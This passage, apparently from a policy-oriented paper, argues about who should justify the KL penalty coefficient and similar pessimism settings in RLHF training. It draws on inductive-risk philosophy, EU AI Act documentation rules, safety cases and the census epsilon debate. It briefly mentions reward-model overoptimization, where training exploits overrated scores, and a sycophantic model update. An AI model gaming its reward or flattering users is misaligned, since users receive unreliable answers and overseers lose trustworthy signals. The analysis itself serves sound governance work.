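where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. Setting this to 10 per cent gives T = √n/2.56. The softmin then deducts 1/(2T) points from each long answer.

| Graded answers | T | Average overrating to guard against | Deduction from the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.95 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 3.90 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 400 | 7.80 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 39.0 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

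Under this rule, pessimism falls as evidence accumulates, which doesn't happen with a β copied from another project. The rule also adjusts to the scale of the scores. If the developer multiplies every score by ten, the standard deviation and T also rise tenfold, and the error probability stays at 10 per cent.

Someone still has to choose the 10 per cent error probability. With 100 grades, choosing 5 per cent would raise the deduction to 0.16, and choosing 20 per cent would lower it to 0.08. These changes are small compared with the forty-fold gap between the two KL coefficients that Montero and colleagues inherited. People can also discuss an error probability without knowing the training code.

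Getting relevant grades is harder. If people grade only the reference policy's answers, their grades provide no evidence about strange text that appears later in training. For such text n is effectively zero, so the rule sets T to zero and allows unlimited pessimism. The developer would have to collect new grades as the policy changes or bring back the KL penalty to limit how far it can move.

### What developers disclose

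Research papers often disclose β but give little reason for it. *Self-Aligned Reward* lists it in a table of settings, next to the batch size. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* is unusually open about its ad hoc choice, and the InstructGPT paper shows how ratings changed with β. Montero and colleagues disclose more than most, including the source of each KL coefficient and the full results of their search for k.

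Kakkar and colleagues explain their schedule for β, but they say that they set the weights in their reward by judgement and did not search for better ones. The reward adds up seven components, with weights from 0.1 to 2. These weights determine the scale of the reward as well as its content, so a reader needs them, along with any normalisation and the KL estimator, to work out how strong a given β is.

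Published values can also be overlooked. In its guide to reproducing published methods, Hugging Face states that the DeepSeekMath paper doesn't specify its hyperparameters, and offers DeepSeek-R1's β of 0.001 instead. But Li and colleagues attribute a value of 0.04 to DeepSeekMath, so someone who follows the guide will use a coefficient one-fortieth of that size.

Less is known about commercial systems. For example, OpenAI's account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update doesn't show how much a low score on one reward signal counted against a high score on another, or how strongly training held the model to its earlier behaviour.

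## Who should justify the chosen value

If a developer publishes the coefficient, outsiders can see which value it chose, but not whether that value suits the people who will rely on the model. The duty to justify the choice to those people might fall on the engineers who ran the tests, the company that sells the model, the businesses that build on it, the authorities that allow it onto the market, or no one at all.

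### Tuning for performance

One can argue that β needs no more justification than the learning rate does. Engineers try a few values and keep the one that works. Users care about how the finished model behaves, and developers can test that directly. In the mathematics experiments by Hatamizadeh and colleagues, four values of β gave accuracies within a point of each other, so justifying any one of them in writing would have been unnecessary.

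But whether a setting "works" depends on the measure used, and that measure can miss the errors that the setting controls. Suppose lowering β raises a model's rate of dangerous answers from one in a million to one in 100,000. Even at the higher rate, there is only a 5 per cent chance that a benchmark of 5,000 questions will produce a dangerous answer. On a service that gives 10 million answers a day, the change would add 90 dangerous answers daily. An engineer who picks the lower value because it gains half a point on the benchmark accepts that risk, perhaps without knowing it.

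The objection is right where tests cover everything that could go wrong. If a model only writes proofs, a program checks them, and nobody uses a proof that fails, good results are enough to justify the value of β. The objection is also right that β isn't the only setting that affects how far a policy moves. The number of training steps does too, so a justification should cover every setting that determines how far training follows a doubtful score.

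### How much evidence is enough

The reply has the same form as an argument about science that Rudner (1953) made famous in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would demand much more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of such mistakes inductive risk, a term that Henschen traces to Carl Hempel in *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk*.

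A simple rule makes the point exact. If accepting a true hypothesis brings a benefit and accepting a false one does harm, accepting it is worthwhile when

probability that it is true > harm / (harm + benefit).

The threshold is 50 per cent if the harm equals the benefit and 99 per cent if the harm is 99 times the benefit. Evidence can supply the probability but not the ratio of harm to benefit.

The earlier example of conservative Q-learning with two recorded actions fits this rule. Action B looked better than action A, perhaps through luck, and a low α favoured B while a higher one favoured A. Wrongly choosing B loses half a point, and so does wrongly avoiding it. A developer who minds both losses equally should keep α low if the chance that B is better exceeds 50 per cent. A developer with the same records who minds a harmful choice ten times as much as a missed gain should keep α low only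 if that chance exceeds 91 per cent.

Jeffrey (1956) replied to Rudner that scientists neither accept nor reject hypotheses, and that they can assign probabilities and let others decide what to do. Rudner had anticipated this and answered that stating a probability means accepting a hypothesis about that probability. That answer is weak, because a person can have a degree of belief without first accepting a claim about it. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for people who advise policy-makers. Her defense rests partly on the form in which they have to communicate their results.

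Training teams are even less able than advisers to leave the choice to others. Training requires one value of β and produces one set of weights, so the team can't give its customers a probability and let them choose. The same is true of the softmin temperature and α. But in best-of-n sampling, n can change after training, so a developer could publish how results vary with n and leave both the choice and the duty to justify it to the business that runs the model.

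In 2000, the philosopher of science Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument from the final verdict on a hypothesis to earlier steps in a study, such as how pathologists classify ambiguous tumours in rats exposed to dioxin. Choosing a training coefficient is an early step of this kind. In her 2009 book *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal*, Douglas argues that values may help decide how much evidence is enough but may not replace evidence. By this standard, a company may choose a low β because mistakes would do little harm, but not because a deadline makes it convenient to believe that the reward model is accurate.

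The argument only partly applies to AI training. In Henschen's version, the scientist assigns a probability and then decides whether it is high enough. A designer who sets a quantilizer's fraction from an expected and a tolerable cost does something similar, but a team that copies β from an earlier paper assigns no probability. Rudner would still find a value judgement here, since he was analysing what the method requires, not what scientists have in mind. Many values of β were adopted in the same way as the usual significance levels of 5, 1 and 0.3 per cent, which, according to a statistics textbook he quotes, became "established in practice without any rigid theoretical justification".

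A more serious difference is that drugs and belt buckles can have separate thresholds, while a single β applies to requests for both bedtime stories and drug doses, so no value will suit both. Some developers also use the penalty to preserve variety, not because they doubt the reward, so inductive risk may explain only part of their choice of β.

### Engineers and the company

Engineers are best placed to supply the evidence. Only they can train the model at several values and compare the results, and only they know how the code scales the reward and estimates the KL divergence. But they often don't know who will use the model or how much harm a bad answer would do, and their expertise gives them no special authority to decide how many useful answers to give up to prevent one dangerous answer.

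The company can find out who its users are, and it profits from them. Teichmann (2026) argues that control, foreseeability, benefit and capability should determine who bears which duties, and concludes that those who design and train foundation models should bear the early duties of transparency and safety. All four considerations apply to a company choosing a training coefficient.

Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, reach a similar conclusion from the duty of care that manufacturers owe their customers. They distinguish recklessness, which is knowing of a risk and taking too few precautions, from negligence, which is not knowing of a risk when one perhaps should have. In their example, a driver who knows the car's brakes are bad is reckless, and one who never had them checked is negligent. Similarly, a company that sees overoptimization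 in its tests and releases the model anyway is closer to recklessness, while one that copies a coefficient and never tests it on its own reward model is closer to negligence.

They also describe a 2018 crash in which one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber had disabled an automatic braking system, and its replacement delayed hard braking by one second to confirm the emergency and avoid false alarms. Just before impact the car was travelling at 39 miles an hour, or about 17 metres a second. The delay traded false alarms against late braking, much as a training coefficient trades missed improvements against exploits. The chair of the US National Transportation Safety Board criticised Uber's "inadequate safety culture", though the board named the test driver's distraction as the probable cause. Prosecutors charged only the driver, who says she believed that automatic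 braking was on.

The case is a good reason to hold the company responsible for such a number. Otherwise, the blame is likely to fall on whoever is nearest to the accident, who may not have known the number existed.

### Users who would choose differently

Users bear much of the risk, so perhaps they should decide how much to take. Clatterbuck and colleagues consider this idea for AI agents, which act with little supervision. Suppose two people both value dinner at a popular restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one, and both have a 50 per cent chance of getting a table at the popular one. One takes the chance and the other books the mediocre place. An agent given only their tastes and the odds couldn't make the right choice for both.

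An agent could act as a proxy that copies its user's attitude to risk, or as a tool whose attitude the developer fixes. Clatterbuck and colleagues see a place for both but favour guardrails, because a user may want an agent to take reckless risks with other people's safety. For example, someone who hates being late might get a self-driving car that drives 30 miles an hour over the speed limit, endangering pedestrians who haven't consented to the risk.

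They also doubt that an agent could learn a user's attitude precisely. People's choices between hypothetical lotteries don't predict their actual behaviour well. General self-descriptions are more reliable but coarse. Letting users choose from a menu may work better. They reproduce an investment company's table of model portfolios, in which the conservative one returned 8.1 per cent a year with a maximum loss of 14 per cent, and the aggressive one returned 10 per cent with a maximum loss of 44.4 per cent. A developer could likewise train a model at three values of β and publish how often each version gives useful and harmful answers.

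When the developer doesn't know what users want, the philosopher Lara Buchak would choose for them as if they had the most cautious attitude within reason. For example, a driver who finds the back seat belts broken needs the passengers' permission to set off, but not to repair the belts first and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this approach takes only losses into account. A client whose financial adviser is too timid also has grounds for complaint, because the client misses the chance of higher returns.

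Buchak's rule is also hard to apply to a training coefficient because it isn't always clear which setting is the cautious one. A high β guards against new exploits but preserves whatever flattery or error the reference policy already had. Users' attitudes to risk also don't settle how far to trust a reward model. Cautious and bold users should both want its errors corrected, and neither can see how large those errors are. Users can reasonably say how they weigh a harmful answer against a useless one, but the developer has to estimate how often each will occur.

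### What European law requires

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, and that everyone with a stake should help negotiate those standards. That could give the public a say in, for example, how often a medical assistant may give dangerous advice. It would make less sense for the public to set β itself, because the same β can be a strong penalty in one company's code and a weak one in another's. Regulators could instead set the standard and require companies to show how their settings meet it.

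European Union law already requires some of this justification. The AI Act's *Annex XI* lists what providers of general-purpose models must document, including "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made". Providers must also describe what the model is designed to optimise for and the relevance of its parameters, in as much detail as suits the model's size and risk. The annex doesn't mention training coefficients. "Parameters" might include them, but elsewhere in the annex the word means the model's weights. A coefficient that strongly affects behaviour is probably a key design choice, though a company could argue otherwise.

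The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can sign voluntarily to help show that they comply, turns the annex into a form. In the "Decision rationale" field, the provider explains how and why it made key design choices in training, with a recommended 200 words for all of them. Another field, with 400 words, covers the training process. The sample entry for that field names the optimiser and the number of passes over the preference data but includes no penalty or coefficient, so a provider who follows it would leave β out.

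Only the EU's AI Office and national authorities can request these two fields, and they have to state their purpose and keep the answers confidential. Businesses that build on the model don't receive them, but they can ask for further information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and the provider should normally answer within 14 days. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt if they meet certain conditions and the model poses no systemic risk.

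*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that these duties have applied since 2 August 2025 and that the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now demand documents, evaluate models and order changes. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. But *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff shortly before enforcement began. A unit that small can ask a company for its reasons but can't retrain the model at other settings to check them.

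For high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine, the AI Act Service Desk's *Annex 4* goes further and calls for decisions about trade-offs between technical solutions, which is closer to what a pessimism setting involves. But 高 reports that the EU has postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products to 2 August 2028.

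### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power rely on them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because new capabilities make AI models hard to analyse as rigorously as systems in those industries.

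This would be a natural place to justify a coefficient, since the document has to exist while the team can still change the value. But OpenAI groups its early guidelines under technical safeguards, operational guidelines and investigations of misalignment incidents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, similarly covers containing models during research, monitoring them inside the company and protecting against misuse after release. These measures mainly limit the damage a badly trained model could do. None of the headings concerns how training weighs its reward signals.

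The company's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses catastrophic risks under California law and systemic risks under the AI Act. A coefficient that made a model somewhat too flattering might fit neither definition, even if it affected hundreds of millions of conversations.

Outside assessors could fill some of the gap. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November, announces that four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. If OpenAI gave them the records of its training sweeps, they could check why it chose a coefficient without OpenAI having to publish its methods.

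### The precedent of epsilon

Statisticians have already had a public argument about a single number of this kind. Differential privacy protects people in a dataset by adding random noise to published results. Its parameter, ε, limits how much any one person's record can affect what comes out:

probability of a result with the record ≤ e^ε × probability without it,

and the same holds with the two cases swapped. A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise.

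In the table, someone starts out 1 per cent sure of a fact about a person and learns as much as ε allows. The last column gives the average size of the noise if the Laplace mechanism, a standard method, uses all of ε on one count.

| ε | Largest factor | Highest certainty after publication | Average noise on one count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 10 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 1 |
| 4 | 55 | 36% | 0.25 |
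| 10.3 | 30,000 | 99.7% | 0.10 |
| 17.14 | 28 million | practically 100% | 0.06 |

In *Differential Privacy in Practice: Expose your Epsilons!* (2019), Cynthia Dwork, Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed people who had implemented differential privacy and found no clear consensus on how to choose ε. They proposed a public Epsilon Registry, where organisations would record their choices so that others could compare and learn from them.

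The US Census Bureau went through this process in public for the 2020 census. It applied trial settings to data from the 2010 census, released the results and invited comments. Many users complained that the noise made the figures for small places and groups unreliable. For data on people, ε was 4 in trial files from 2020 and 10.3 in April 2021. That June, a committee of senior officials settled on 17.14, with another 2.47 for housing data. The Bureau spread this privacy budget over a huge number of statistics, so each one was much noisier than the table's last row suggests. Still, the privacy guarantee taken alone had become very weak. Because the process was public, people who needed accurate figures could argue for them, and they may have been better organised than the people whose privacy was at stake.

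The quantilizer fraction q is the most similar of the five pessimism settings to ε, because both cap the factor by which a probability can rise. A q of 0.01 corresponds to an ε of log 100, or 4.6. A registry of quantilizer fractions would make sense if it also recorded the trusted distributions. β is much less similar to ε, because the meaning of a given β varies between projects, while an ε of 1 has the same mathematical meaning in every dataset. A registry of bare β values would therefore encourage misleading comparisons.

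The trade-off also differs. Lowering ε always increases privacy and reduces accuracy, but when β is so low that training exploits the reward model, raising it can make answers both safer and more useful. A value judgement is needed only once further caution would make answers less useful. Finally, the Bureau is a public body with a legal duty of confidentiality and no competitors, so it had less reason than an AI company to keep its settings secret.

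### A written justification for β

In a hypothetical example, a company trains an assistant to answer health questions. Its engineers train the model at four values of β, and doctors grade 2,000 answers from each version.

| β | KL divergence (nats) | Useful answers | Dangerous answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 60% | 2 in 2,000 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 68% | 4 in 2,000 |
| 0.05 | 15 | 71% | 12 in 2,000 |
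| 0.02 | 30 | 66% | 40 in 2,000 |

The engineers can reject 0.02 without any value judgement, because 0.05 and 0.1 are both safer and more useful. Choosing among the rest requires a rate of exchange. Going from 0.2 to 0.1 adds 80 useful answers for each extra dangerous one. Going from 0.1 to 0.05 adds only 7.5. An adequate entry in the company's records might read:

> The head of the product approved a β of 0.1 points per nat. The code subtracts β times the log ratio from the reward without rescaling the reward scores, which have a standard deviation of 1 point on the reference policy's answers. This penalty is meant to limit dangerous advice that the reward model overrates. It does not correct faults that the reference policy already had. Doctors graded 2,000 answers at each of four values of β. A β of 0.02 gave more dangerous answers and fewer useful ones than 0.1. The medical director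 judged that one dangerous answer outweighs 50 useful ones, which favours 0.1 over 0.05. The advantage of 0.1 over 0.2 is uncertain because it is based on only six dangerous answers in total. The true rate of dangerous answers at 0.1 could be as high as 0.5 per cent. The company will repeat the test if it changes the reward model, the length of training or the intended users.

The entry fits within the 200 words allowed by the European Commission's form, but would leave little room for other design choices. Engineers elsewhere could use it to work out how strong the penalty is. Doctors and patients could dispute the figure of 50 without understanding KL divergence, and a regulator could ask why the company didn't grade more answers before choosing 0.1 over 0.2. A business that wanted to use the same model to write fiction, where a dangerous passage might outweigh only five useful ones, could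 see from the table that 0.05 would suit it better.
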